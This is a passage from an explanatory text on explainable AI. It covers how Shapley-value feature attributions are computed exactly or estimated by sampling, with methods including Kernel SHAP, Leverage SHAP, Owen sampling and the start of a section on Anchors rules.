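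Feature j comes last in one of every n orderings. The term for those orderings, averaged over the reference rows, is the 2008 difference. The rest of the weight goes to comparisons at other points of the input space.

The textbook chapter groups the formula by the size of S. There are (n−1)!/(s!(n−1−s)!) subsets of size s without j, and together they have a weight of 1/n. Every size from 0 to n − 1 therefore counts equally, so on average only half of the other features have the instance's values. The strict comparison has 14% of the weight for Henry's seven features, 5% for 20 features and 1% for 100. A few more comparisons are strict by coincidence, because the reference row matches the instance on all the features it fills in.

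A feature's Shapley value can therefore be nonzero even if changing that feature alone would not change the prediction, as in "1 OR 1". This is a defect if the user wants to know which single change would alter the output. If the user wants to know how the features together moved the prediction away from the average, comparisons at points other than the instance are necessary, because a reference row usually differs from the instance in many features.

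### The cost of full enumeration

Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and thirty have 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. With only 100 reference rows, evaluating every subset takes 105 million model runs for 20 features and 107 billion for 30. At a million runs per second, one explanation takes less than two minutes in the smaller case and about 30 hours in the larger one.

The 2009 method avoided the reference rows by training a new classifier on each subset of the features and using that classifier's prediction as the value of the subset. But 20 features would require over a million training runs. The analyst would also need the training data and the learning algorithm, and most of the values would come from models other than the one in use.

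Enumerating every subset is still practical when there are few inputs. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) calculates exact attributions for 14 factors from 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs of FaIR, a climate model.

Some types of model allow an exact calculation without enumeration. In a linear model, where the effect of changing feature j does not depend on the other features, all marginal contributions of j are equal once we average over the reference rows. Since the weights sum to 1,

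$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar z_j)$$

where β_j is the coefficient and z̄_j the feature's mean over the reference rows. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula for independent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that it also holds for correlated ones, provided that the values for the missing features do not depend on the values of the features in S. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. At (1/2, 1/3), the attributions are 1 and −1. They cancel, and the output is 4, which is also the average.

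Decision trees, forests and boosted trees also have an exact algorithm, Interventional TreeSHAP. According to Chen and colleagues, its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of reference rows. The algorithm handles one leaf and one reference row at a time. A hybrid input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path there. Some tests pass only with the instance's value, some only with the reference value, and some with either. The algorithm therefore considers only the features on that path, and a short formula gives their shares of the leaf's value. The algorithm then adds these shares over leaves and trees and averages them over reference rows.

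The exact result does not apply to the other definition of v(S) from the first section, which averages only over inputs that share the instance's values in S. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that computing Shapley values under that definition from the rows of a data set is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conclude that an older, well-known tree algorithm that aims at this definition cannot be fixed to give exact results in a reasonable time.

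If the features are independent, the two definitions agree. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that, in that case, computing the attributions is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The attributions can be used to compute the average because, by efficiency, they sum to the output minus that average. To compute the attributions from average outputs, Van den Broeck and colleagues increase the probability that each feature has the instance's value, compute the average output under several such settings, and solve a system of linear equations for the total of v over all subsets of each size.

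Linear regression and decision trees pass this test. Logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units fail it, because their average output is #P-hard to compute. For logistic regression, that output is the predicted probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so an analyst can explain them with the linear formula instead. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) extends the list of passing models to sums of products of one-feature functions, with attributions that are exact or within an error the user sets in advance. For other models with many features, the analyst has to sample.

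### Drawing orderings and reference rows together

The 2010 algorithm estimates the attribution of one feature j for one instance x:

1. Choose the number of draws m and set a running total to 0.
2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
3. Draw a random reference row z.
4. Build a hybrid input with the instance's values for j and for all features before j in the ordering, and the values of z for the rest.
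5. Build a second hybrid input that is identical except that j also has its value from z.
6. Run the model on both and add the difference between the outputs to the total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are m differences, and divide the total by m.

Step 2 selects a subset S with the probability that the Shapley formula assigns to it, because S consists of the features that come before j in the ordering. Step 3 uses a single reference row instead of averaging over all of them. Each draw takes two runs of the model, and the algorithm never calculates any v(S). The sampling error comes from both the ordering and the reference row, which vary from draw to draw.

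The first section's comparison between a first-class and a third-class man of 39 is one possible draw for Henry's class. In that draw, sex comes before class in the ordering and the other features come after it.

In "1 OR 1", two orderings and four reference rows give eight equally likely draws for each input. For the first input, the difference is 1 if it comes first in the ordering and the reference row is (0,0), and 0 in the other seven cases. The average is 1/8, which matches the exact calculation, and the variance is 1/8 − 1/64 = 0.109.

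In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew z uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values, so rare values counted as much as common ones. Their 2014 version allows other distributions, but the derivation still assumes the features are independent. If z is instead a random row of a data set, the same steps estimate the Shapley value for this report's value function, whether or not the features are correlated.

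### How many draws are enough

The estimate is unbiased, so the standard-error formula from the first section applies. If σ² is the variance of a single draw and the error is to stay below e with 99% probability, the analyst needs

$$m=\frac{2.576^2\,\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

draws. If the output is a probability, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. For an error below 0.01, the worst case is then about 65,000 draws per feature, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rounding. The number does not depend on how many features the model has. The total for an explanation therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas enumeration doubles with each one:

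| Features | Model runs for all subsets, 100 reference rows | Model runs for sampling, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12,800 | 910,000 |
| 20 | 105 million | 2.6 million |
| 30 | 107 billion | 3.9 million |

For a model as small as the Titanic forest, enumeration can be the cheaper choice.

The guarantee applies to each feature separately, so with 20 features, the chance that at least one error exceeds 0.01 can be as high as 20%. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* shows that the number of orderings needed to cover all features at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. An error of 0.01 may also be too large. It is larger in magnitude than Henry's attributions for both kinds of relatives, −0.009 and −0.005, and could easily reverse their order. Researchers have developed tests for this problem since 2021. Reducing the error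 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many draws.

In practice, the variances were well below 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained eight types of classifier on 23 data sets and drew 50,000 samples per feature. The largest variance for any feature was 0.44, on an artificial chessboard pattern, which reduces the number of samples needed to about 29,000. The largest was 0.22 on breast cancer data and 0.03 on the Arrhythmia data set, where about 2,000 samples would be enough. Most of the largest variances came from neural networks.

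The variance depends on what the model has learned. Explaining a logistic regression that had learned no pattern from random data took few draws, because its output hardly changed with the inputs. Explaining a neural network that had overfitted the same data took more, and the explanation correctly describes a pattern that exists only in the model.

They also compared estimates with exact values, which they could do only on small artificial problems. About 1,000 draws per feature gave reasonably small errors, and with more than 10,000 draws, all estimates were very close to the exact attributions. This agrees with the formula. In "1 OR 1", 99% of estimates fall within 0.027 of 1/8 after 1,000 draws and within 0.009 after 10,000.

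On a 2 GHz laptop, meeting the target of 0.01 at 99% took almost no time for small data sets and less than a minute for most larger ones. The exception was Arrhythmia, with 279 features, where one explanation of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features, and added that people would struggle to read such a long explanation.

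The average variance over Arrhythmia's features was at most 0.001, so about 19,000 draws in total would have been enough if each feature had received only as many as it needed. High variance therefore cannot be the cause. The remaining explanations are slow predictions, or draws spent on features that hardly affect the output.

### Spending the draws better

The 2014 paper addresses the second of these problems. Its adaptive version makes a minimum number of draws for every feature, then gives each further draw to the feature whose expected error would fall the most. A feature that never changes the output soon stops receiving draws. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also tried quasi-random sequences, which cover the possible draws more evenly than random numbers do. Both methods reduced the error for a given number of draws, but adaptive sampling helped far more. With it, they could explain predictions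 from a few dozen features within seconds.

Another approach uses each ordering for all features. Starting from the reference row, the analyst switches the features to the instance's values one at a time and records each change in the output. This takes n + 1 model runs for n differences, compared with 2n runs in the 2010 algorithm, and the differences add up exactly to the instance's output minus the reference row's. But every feature then receives the same number of draws.

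Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches, among others, on boosted trees, for which they could calculate the exact attributions. With 10 and 79 features, the most accurate estimator was a version of Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to sampled subsets. With 280 features, adaptive methods that treat each feature separately converged fastest. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the 10-feature data slowed all the estimators, but it slowed the adaptive ones least.

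Many programs also pair each ordering with its reverse. If a feature has a large effect early in an ordering and a small one late, the two results balance out. With two features, there are only two orderings, so a pair gives the exact attribution for that reference row. Chen and colleagues recommend the technique as simple and effective. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* points out that it helps only if the two results are negatively correlated.

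Pairing an ordering with its reverse does not always help. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ is 1 and exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The row to explain is (1,1,1), and the only reference row is (0,0,0). Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output only when x₁ is in the middle of the ordering. If x₁ is in the middle of an ordering, it is also in the middle of the reverse, and if it is first or last, it is still at one end. The reverse therefore always repeats the first result and adds no information about x₁.

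### A feature alone and a feature in context

Even an exact Shapley value is a single number for effects that may differ greatly between subsets. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates the effect of a feature on its own from its effect together with the others. For each reference row z, he runs the model on four inputs: the instance, the reference row, the reference row with only feature j taken from the instance, and the instance with only j taken from the reference row. Averages over the reference rows then give three quantities:

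- A, the effect of j alone: v({j}) − v(empty set)
- B, the effect of j in context: v(all features) − v(all except j)
- C, the effect of the rest without j: v(all except j) − v(empty set)

B − A is the joint part of the effect, and it is 0 if the model is additive in j. B is the strict comparison and equals the 2008 difference.

A set of rules uses these numbers to give each feature one of six labels. A feature is inactive if A and B are both negligible, standalone if they are about equal, reversed if they have opposite signs, and amplified if B is larger than A in size. When the context weakens the effect, the label depends on C. The feature is redundant if the rest alone reproduces at least half of the lost effect, and gated if it does not.

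The first input of an OR at (1,1) and the first input of an AND at (1,0) show why C is useful:

| Model and instance | A | B | C | B − A | Shapley value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1,1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 | redundant |
| AND at (1,0) | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 | gated |

The OR and the AND have the same Shapley values and interactions and differ only in C, although the other input makes the first input unnecessary in the OR and blocks it in the AND.

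Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks that he had trained on data from known functions. The models' labels matched those for the true function in about 95% of cases. The user sets the smallest effect that counts as relevant, and the match rate fell to between 60% and 70% when Oh lowered this threshold from 10% to 1% of the output's standard deviation. In a harder test, which involved identifying the logical relation behind an effect, the method recognized 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated cases, while interaction values alone identified none.

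On four real data sets, 45% to 57% of pairs with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted alone in one and was amplified in the other. Shapley methods can also provide much of this information. When Oh applied his rules to Shapley interaction values and included the total attribution of the other features, they were about as accurate as with his own method.

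For n features and 100 reference rows, the method takes about 300n + 100 model runs, or 6,100 for 20 features, compared with 105 million for all subsets. It also avoids testing every pair of features. With 50 features, screening them first and then testing pairs among the top 12 took 4 seconds instead of 41. However, Oh found that the method took 1.4 to 15 times as long to run as a SHAP program that samples orderings.

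The method takes little computation relative to enumeration because it leaves out most of the subsets. A and B are the marginal contributions for the smallest and the largest possible S. Their combined weight in the Shapley value is 2/n, which is 100% for two features, 29% for Henry's seven and 10% for 20. In the example with three inputs, x₁ has no effect alone or once both other inputs have switched, so A and B are both 0 and the method labels x₁ inactive. But its Shapley value is 1/3, because it changes the output whenever exactly one of the others has switched. Oh acknowledges that the labels do not identify which features produce a joint effect, and he has not yet tested whether they help people understand a prediction.

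## Estimating importance by regression on sampled subsets, from 2016

The sampling algorithm of 2010 uses each pair of model runs to estimate the importance of a single feature. From 2016, researchers switched many features at random, recorded the outputs and fitted a linear regression to them. The coefficients are the attributions, and every model run helps to estimate all of them. LIME, the best-known early method of this kind, does not return Shapley values, but the same regression does with different weights on the samples.

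### LIME's on/off patterns

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe LIME for text and images. They first translate the instance into a list of switches, all of them on. A text has one switch for each distinct word, and an image has one for each super-pixel, a connected patch of similar pixels. The procedure is then:

1. Draw an on/off pattern by choosing at random how many switches stay on, and then which ones.
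2. Build the matching input. Delete the words that are off, or paint the patches that are off grey.
3. Run the model on this input and record the output.
4. Give the pattern a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, for example 5,000 times.
6. Select at most K switches with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear regression to those K.

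For text, D is the cosine distance. A pattern that keeps half of the words is at a distance of 0.29 from the full text, and one that keeps a quarter is at 0.5. If σ is 0.25, their weights are 0.25 and 0.02.

Each sampled input is a hybrid in which the features that are switched on have the instance's values and all others have values from one fixed reference, which is an empty text or a grey picture. Two random on/off patterns usually differ in many features, so few pairs of runs make a ceteris-paribus comparison, in which only one feature changes. The regression separates the features' effects by assuming that they add up. If they don't, the coefficients depend on which patterns have the most weight.

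Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguishes newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right for 94% of the held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. With 5,000 patterns, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

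For tables, the LIME software by default divides each numerical feature into quarters of the training data. To draw a row, it picks a quarter for each numerical feature at random, in proportion to the training data, and then a value within that quarter. A numerical feature counts as on if its value lands in the instance's own quarter, and a categorical feature counts as on if the drawn category matches the instance's. If the top quarter of ages starts at 38, a row in which Henry's age is on may contain 40 or 60 instead of 47. Numerical features that are on therefore match the instance's values only roughly, whereas a word that is on in a text is exactly the original word. The software also draws each feature separately, so the values that replace Henry's do not come from any one passenger.

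### Weights that return Shapley values

LIME's distance and σ are rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, found weights for which the regression returns Shapley values. For a subset of s features out of n, the weight is

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With four features, a subset of size 1 has a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25:

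| Size of S | Number of subsets | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. The regression must therefore fit both exactly, which means the intercept equals v(empty set) and the coefficients sum to v(all features) minus v(empty set). Software can build these two constraints into the regression or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

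Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They explain the link to regression by noting that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and that the average of a set of numbers is also the best least-squares estimate of them.

The Boolean rule from the previous sections shows how much the weights matter. The output is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and the instance is (0,0,1,0). If an analyst calculates v(S) for all 16 subsets and fits a linear regression, three choices of weights give three explanations:

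| Weights | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all on the patterns closest to the instance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | −0.188 | −0.063 | −0.063 | 0 | −0.313 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.167 | −0.042 | −0.042 | 0 | −0.25 |

The first row is the limit of LIME's weights as σ becomes very small. Only the full set and the sets with one feature missing then affect the regression, so it reproduces the 2008 difference and its zeros. A very large σ gives the second row if every pattern occurs equally often. The third row contains the exact Shapley values, and only its sum matches the gap of −0.25 between the output and the average output.

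The Kernel SHAP regression still fits this rule badly. For the subset containing only A2 and A3, it predicts 0.167, while the true v(S) is 0. The additive model is wrong, but its coefficients are exact Shapley values because the regression only has to average the marginal contributions correctly.

In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared the two kinds of weights on a decision tree with 10 features. LIME's weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects for that tree, and changed the size of the effects for a second tree, which used 3 of 100 features. Drawing more samples would not make the two methods agree, because neither difference is a sampling error.

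### Which subsets tell the most

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the derivation proves the regression returns Shapley values when all subsets are available. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so Kernel SHAP has to sample them, drawing each with probability proportional to π(S).

Very small and very large subsets are the most informative. If only one feature is on, the change from v(empty set) is due to that feature alone, and if only one is off, the gap to v(all features) is due to that one. With ten of the 20 features on, the effects of ten features are mixed together in one number. The Shapley formula also gives more weight to each very small or very large subset, because every size has equal total weight and there are only 20 subsets of size 1 but 184,756 of size 10. The value of a single-feature subset therefore enters that feature's attribution with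 a weight of 1/20, compared with about 1 in 1.8 million for the value of a ten-feature subset.

With 20 features, Kernel SHAP makes 30% of its draws from the 40 subsets of size 1 or 19. Out of 200 draws, about 59 fall on those subsets, and nearly half of the 59 repeat an earlier one.

To test the method, Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of their two trees 200 times for each number of model runs they tried. With the same number of runs, the regression came closer to the exact attributions than ordering-based sampling did, particularly when they added a lasso penalty. The second tree ignores 97 of its 100 features, which suits a lasso penalty, so the comparison on that tree favours their method.

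Reports of later methods usually count evaluations of v(S), each of which takes one model run per reference row.

### A small bias for a lower variance

Kernel SHAP solves the regression using only the sampled subsets. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not establish whether the result is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the exact attribution. This average is hard to calculate because the solution multiplies the inverse of one sampled quantity, which records how often pairs of features are on together, by another, which records the outputs.

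Covert and Lee noticed that the first quantity depends only on π(S), not on the model, so it can be calculated exactly. Replacing the sampled version with the exact one gives a provably unbiased estimator and a formula for its standard errors. They then explained one prediction from census income data 250 times with each version. Nearly all of the error in both versions was variance, which was much higher in the unbiased one. Results on more instances and two other data sets agreed, and they recommend the original version.

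An additive model shows why the original does better. The regression fits every sampled value of such a model exactly, so the original returns the exact attributions once it has enough different subsets. The unbiased version combines exact frequencies with sampled outputs, and the two do not quite match, so its estimates still vary from run to run.

### Complements and repeats

Covert and Lee also proposed drawing each subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out. If S contains class and sex, the complement contains Henry's other five features.

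Pairing removes the error from interactions between two features. Under the two constraints, the fitted coefficients depend only on the difference between the two values in each pair. If two features add an amount I to v(S) when both are on, the difference contains +I if S includes both, −I if it includes neither, and 0 if it includes one. Two features that don't interact would produce the same numbers if each contributed I/2 when on and −I/2 when off, so the regression splits I equally between the two features, as the Shapley value does. For a model with 20 features and no interactions among three or more features, 19 suitable pairs of subsets and the two extreme sets therefore determine every attribution exactly, using 40 evaluations instead of 1,048,576. Larger interactions still cause errors.

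The proven guarantee is weaker. Covert and Lee show that pairing makes the unbiased version more precise for the same number of evaluations if the value function meets a condition that not all value functions meet. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves a benefit for the regression itself as the number of draws grows. Its four-feature example gives very accurate estimates from 256 draws, but four features have only 16 subsets, so evaluating them all would have given the exact answer.

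Repeated draws are the other source of waste. The SHAP software avoids many of them by taking every subset of a given size if the budget allows. With 20 features and 200 evaluations, it can include all 40 subsets of size 1 or 19 and use the rest for the 380 of size 2 or 18 and for larger groups. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, still draws with replacement but bases each subset's weight on its probability of being drawn at least once instead of the number of times it was drawn. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) samples subsets with unequal probabilities but never draws the same one twice.

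If the analyst samples subsets without replacement and computes each v(S) exactly, the error disappears once the sample includes every subset. If the analyst instead estimates v(S) from 100 random reference rows, the error from the choice of rows remains.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, tested pairing and sampling without replacement in their own estimator, using 5 to 160 evaluations per feature. Pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more in every setting. Sampling without replacement had little effect when there were many features, but typically halved the squared error when there were few, with the reduction reaching a factor of ten as the sample approached the full number of subsets.

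### Drawing by leverage

Kernel SHAP uses the regression weights as drawing probabilities, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic. Statisticians have a more direct measure of how much a regression depends on one data point, the leverage score. A point with high leverage contains information that the others cannot replace. Calculating these scores for a million subsets would normally defeat the purpose of sampling, but Musco and Witter proved that they have a simple form here:

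$$\ell(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

With four features, the leverage scores are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4 for subsets of size 1, 2 and 3. To draw by leverage, one picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. A single-feature subset is still far more likely to be drawn than any given subset of ten, but the extreme sizes no longer receive extra draws as a group. With 20 features, sizes 1 and 19 together receive 11% of the draws instead of 30%. LIME also picks the number of switches uniformly, but then weights the patterns by closeness. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, divides each subset's regression weight by its probability of selection, so the sampled regression still estimates the Shapley values. It also pairs subsets and samples without replacement.

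The method has a guarantee for a limited number of evaluations. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times that of the best possible fit, after a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to

$$n\log(n/\delta)+\frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}$$

A second result uses this to bound the sum of the attributions' squared errors, which is at most εγ times the sum of the squared exact attributions. Here γ is the ratio of what the linear fit misses to what it explains. It is 0 for an additive model and 4/3 for the Boolean rule at (0,0,1,0). The user does not know γ in advance, and the theorem leaves out the constant factor, so neither result can be used to calculate how many evaluations a particular model needs.

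Musco and Witter tested the method on boosted trees, for which they could calculate exact attributions. Their measure was the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact attributions. With ten evaluations per feature, the averages were:

| Data set | Features | Evaluations of v(S) | Plain Kernel SHAP | Optimized Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 80 | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
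| Diabetes | 10 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 120 | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Independent | 60 | 600 | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| Correlated | 60 | 600 | 0.047 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| NHANES | 79 | 790 | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 101 | 1,010 | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The optimized version, which is used in the SHAP software, pairs subsets and avoids repeats. An eighth data set has four features and therefore only 16 subsets, fewer than the 40 evaluations, and both improved methods were exact on it.

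Musco and Witter summarize the gain over the optimized version as about 50%, though it ranges from 92% with 8 features to 29% with 79. These figures are reductions in squared error, and halving the squared error reduces the typical error by only about 30%. Most of the improvement over plain Kernel SHAP comes from the older techniques. For Communities, they lower the squared error from 0.118 to 0.0231, and Leverage SHAP then lowers it to 0.0139. The experiments also used a version that fixes the number of subsets of each size, which the proof does not strictly cover.

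Theory alone does not clearly favour leverage. Musco and Witter report that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved comparable guarantees for Kernel SHAP itself in 2025. *Adalina* (2026) derives explicit limits for the unbiased version. If v(S) always lies between −C and C, then

$$\frac{8C^2\,n\log n}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

evaluations are enough to bring the Euclidean distance between the estimated and exact attributions below ε, with probability 1 − δ. With leverage sampling, the 8 becomes 72. For 20 features, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 254,000 evaluations without leverage sampling and 2.3 million with it. The second number is more than twice the number of subsets. Both are upper limits for the worst case, and Musco and Witter's errors after a few hundred evaluations show how far practice can be from them.

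### Correcting a fitted model

A regression reuses every evaluation but assumes a simple shape. Sampling marginal contributions assumes nothing about the shape but needs many draws. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines the two. The additivity axiom makes this possible, because for any other function g of the subsets

$$\phi_j(v)=\phi_j(g)+\phi_j(v-g)$$

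The analyst fits g to some sampled values of v(S), choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are quick to calculate exactly, such as a tree ensemble. The analyst then uses random draws to estimate only the Shapley values of the remainder v − g, and adds them to those of g. If these draws are separate from the ones used to fit g, the sum is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values of v, however poorly g fits.

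The gain depends on the size of the remainder. If g reduces the standard deviation of one draw from 0.2 to 0.05, the correction needs one sixteenth as many draws for the same standard error. If g reproduces v exactly, every draw of the correction is 0. A linear g would not help if the correction samples marginal contributions, because it subtracts the same constant from each one and so leaves their variance unchanged. g has to capture interactions, and the evaluations used to fit it count towards the total.

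### Spacing the orderings and Owen's integral

Other methods keep the ordering-based sampling of 2010 but choose the orderings more carefully, because random orderings can be similar by chance. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, measure the similarity of two orderings by how many pairs of features they place in the same order. Their first method, kernel herding, adds one ordering at a time, searching for one unlike those already chosen. Two other methods place points evenly on a sphere and convert each point into an ordering.

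Under certain conditions, the error of kernel herding falls in proportion to 1/m for m orderings, compared with 1/√m for random ones, so halving the error takes twice as many orderings instead of four times as many. The time needed to choose the orderings grows with m², so the method is worthwhile only if the model is slow. Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on boosted trees and image networks and reported smaller errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

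Owen sampling, from a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972, replaces orderings with a probability q. Every feature except j joins S independently with probability q, and e_j(q) is the average marginal contribution of j to such a subset. The Shapley value is the average of e_j(q) over all q from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_j=\int_0^1 e_j(q)\,dq$$

At q = 0, S is empty, and the formula compares j alone with nothing. At q = 1, S contains all other features, and the comparison is strict. The first input of "1 OR 1" adds 1/4 only if the second input is not in S, so e(q) = (1 − q)/4. Its average over q is 1/8, as before.

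In practice, the analyst estimates e_j(q) at a few values of q, which must include some between 0 and 1. In the example where x₁ changes the output only if exactly one of the other two inputs is already on, e(q) = 2q(1 − q). This equals 0 when q is 0 or 1, and 1/2 when q is 1/2. Simpson's rule weights the middle value four times as much as each end value and gives (0 + 4 × 1/2 + 0)/6 = 1/3, the exact Shapley value.

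Liu, Parilina and Zhao (preprint, November 2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combine this integral with the idea behind leverage scores. They use 11 values of q when there are up to 20 features and 21 values when there are more, calculate both ends exactly and apply Simpson's rule. At each value in between, simple Owen sampling would draw mostly subsets of similar size, because subsets of those sizes are much more numerous. They therefore spread the draws over more sizes and reweight the results. They plan to sample five subsets per feature, but the number of evaluations can differ because the method evaluates small groups of subsets in full.

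Liu and colleagues aim only to rank the features. They do not adjust the attributions to sum to the correct total, since adding the same amount to each would not change the order. They also describe their estimate at each q as approximate rather than unbiased. Users therefore cannot read the attributions as shares of the prediction, and the paper gives no bound on the error in the attributions or the ranking.

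In Liu and colleagues' experiments, v(S) is the accuracy of a model built with only the features in S, so the method ranks features for a whole data set rather than for a single prediction, and it builds no hybrid inputs. To score a ranking, they remove features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and retrain the model after each removal. They then add up the losses in accuracy, giving later losses less weight.

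| Data set | Features | Score, new method | Score, exact Shapley values | Score, Leverage SHAP | Time, new method | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 15 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.508 | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Adult income | 11 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 58 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Crime | 121 | 0.201 | not feasible | 0.191 | 5 minutes | not feasible |

For boosted trees predicting concrete strength, the new method agreed with the exact ranking on the first seven features and swapped two neighbouring pairs further down. For adult income, also with boosted trees, it scored higher than the exact Shapley values. An estimate cannot be more accurate than the quantity it estimates, so the score measures how useful a ranking is for removing features, and a high score does not show that the sampling error is low.

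### Unbiased, consistent and bounded

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. Ordering-based sampling is unbiased, as are Covert and Lee's modified Kernel SHAP and the regression-adjusted method with separate draws.

The original Kernel SHAP estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the exact value as the number of draws grows. Consistency does not determine how close an estimate is after 1,000 draws, and a consistent estimator may be biased at any finite number of draws.

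An error bound guarantees that the error stays below a limit with a given probability after a given number of evaluations. This is the most useful of these guarantees for a user with a fixed budget, but the limit may depend on an unknown quantity such as γ or be too loose to guide a choice. A bound on the total error also does not guarantee the correct order of two features with similar attributions, and both LIME and SHAP rankings can change between runs.

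All three properties describe how close the estimates are to the Shapley values of one value function. Musco and Witter state that their analysis takes v as given, regardless of how the analyst chose the reference values. The regression works equally well with other definitions of v. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with an average over inputs that share the instance's values in S, then assume independent features to calculate them. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the correctness of Kernel SHAP as dependent on the value function that supplies the outputs for the regression.

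Kernel SHAP can evaluate all four subsets for the removal company's program, which eliminates sampling error. The attribution for the applicant's sex still changes with the reference, from 0.05 when the reference is the whole pool to 0.5 when it is the single woman.

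## Fixing a subset and asking whether the prediction stays the same, from 2018

Shapley values divide a difference in output among all the features. A user may instead want to know which of the instance's values are enough to produce the prediction, whatever values the other features take. To find out, the analyst fixes a subset S of the features at the instance's values, fills in the others in many different ways and checks whether the predicted class ever changes. Each of these hybrid inputs is a completion of S.

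*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses a loan application as its example. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or property owners. Alice has a job, is not male, and rents an apartment in the city centre, so the classifier rejects her.

### Rules that usually hold

Ribeiro and colleagues, who had developed LIME, published a method called Anchors in 2018. It returns a rule, which is a list of the instance's values to hold fixed. The precision of the rule is the share of completions that have the same prediction as the instance:

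$$\mathrm{prec}(S)=P_{z}\big[f(x_S,\ z_{\bar S})=f(x)\big]$$

Here z comes from a sampling distribution that the analyst chooses. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) states the goal as finding the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with confidence at least 1 − δ.

If a classifier returns only 0 or 1, precision is the value function under another name. It equals v(S) when the prediction is 1 and 1 − v(S) when it is 0. For the removal company's applicant, the rule "lifts well" therefore has a precision of 0.9. For Alice, if every combination of the four features is equally common, the figures are:

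| Fixed values | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 1 |
| has a job | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| city centre | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| not male | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| not an owner | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| not male, has a job | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| not male, not an owner | 1 | 0.25 |

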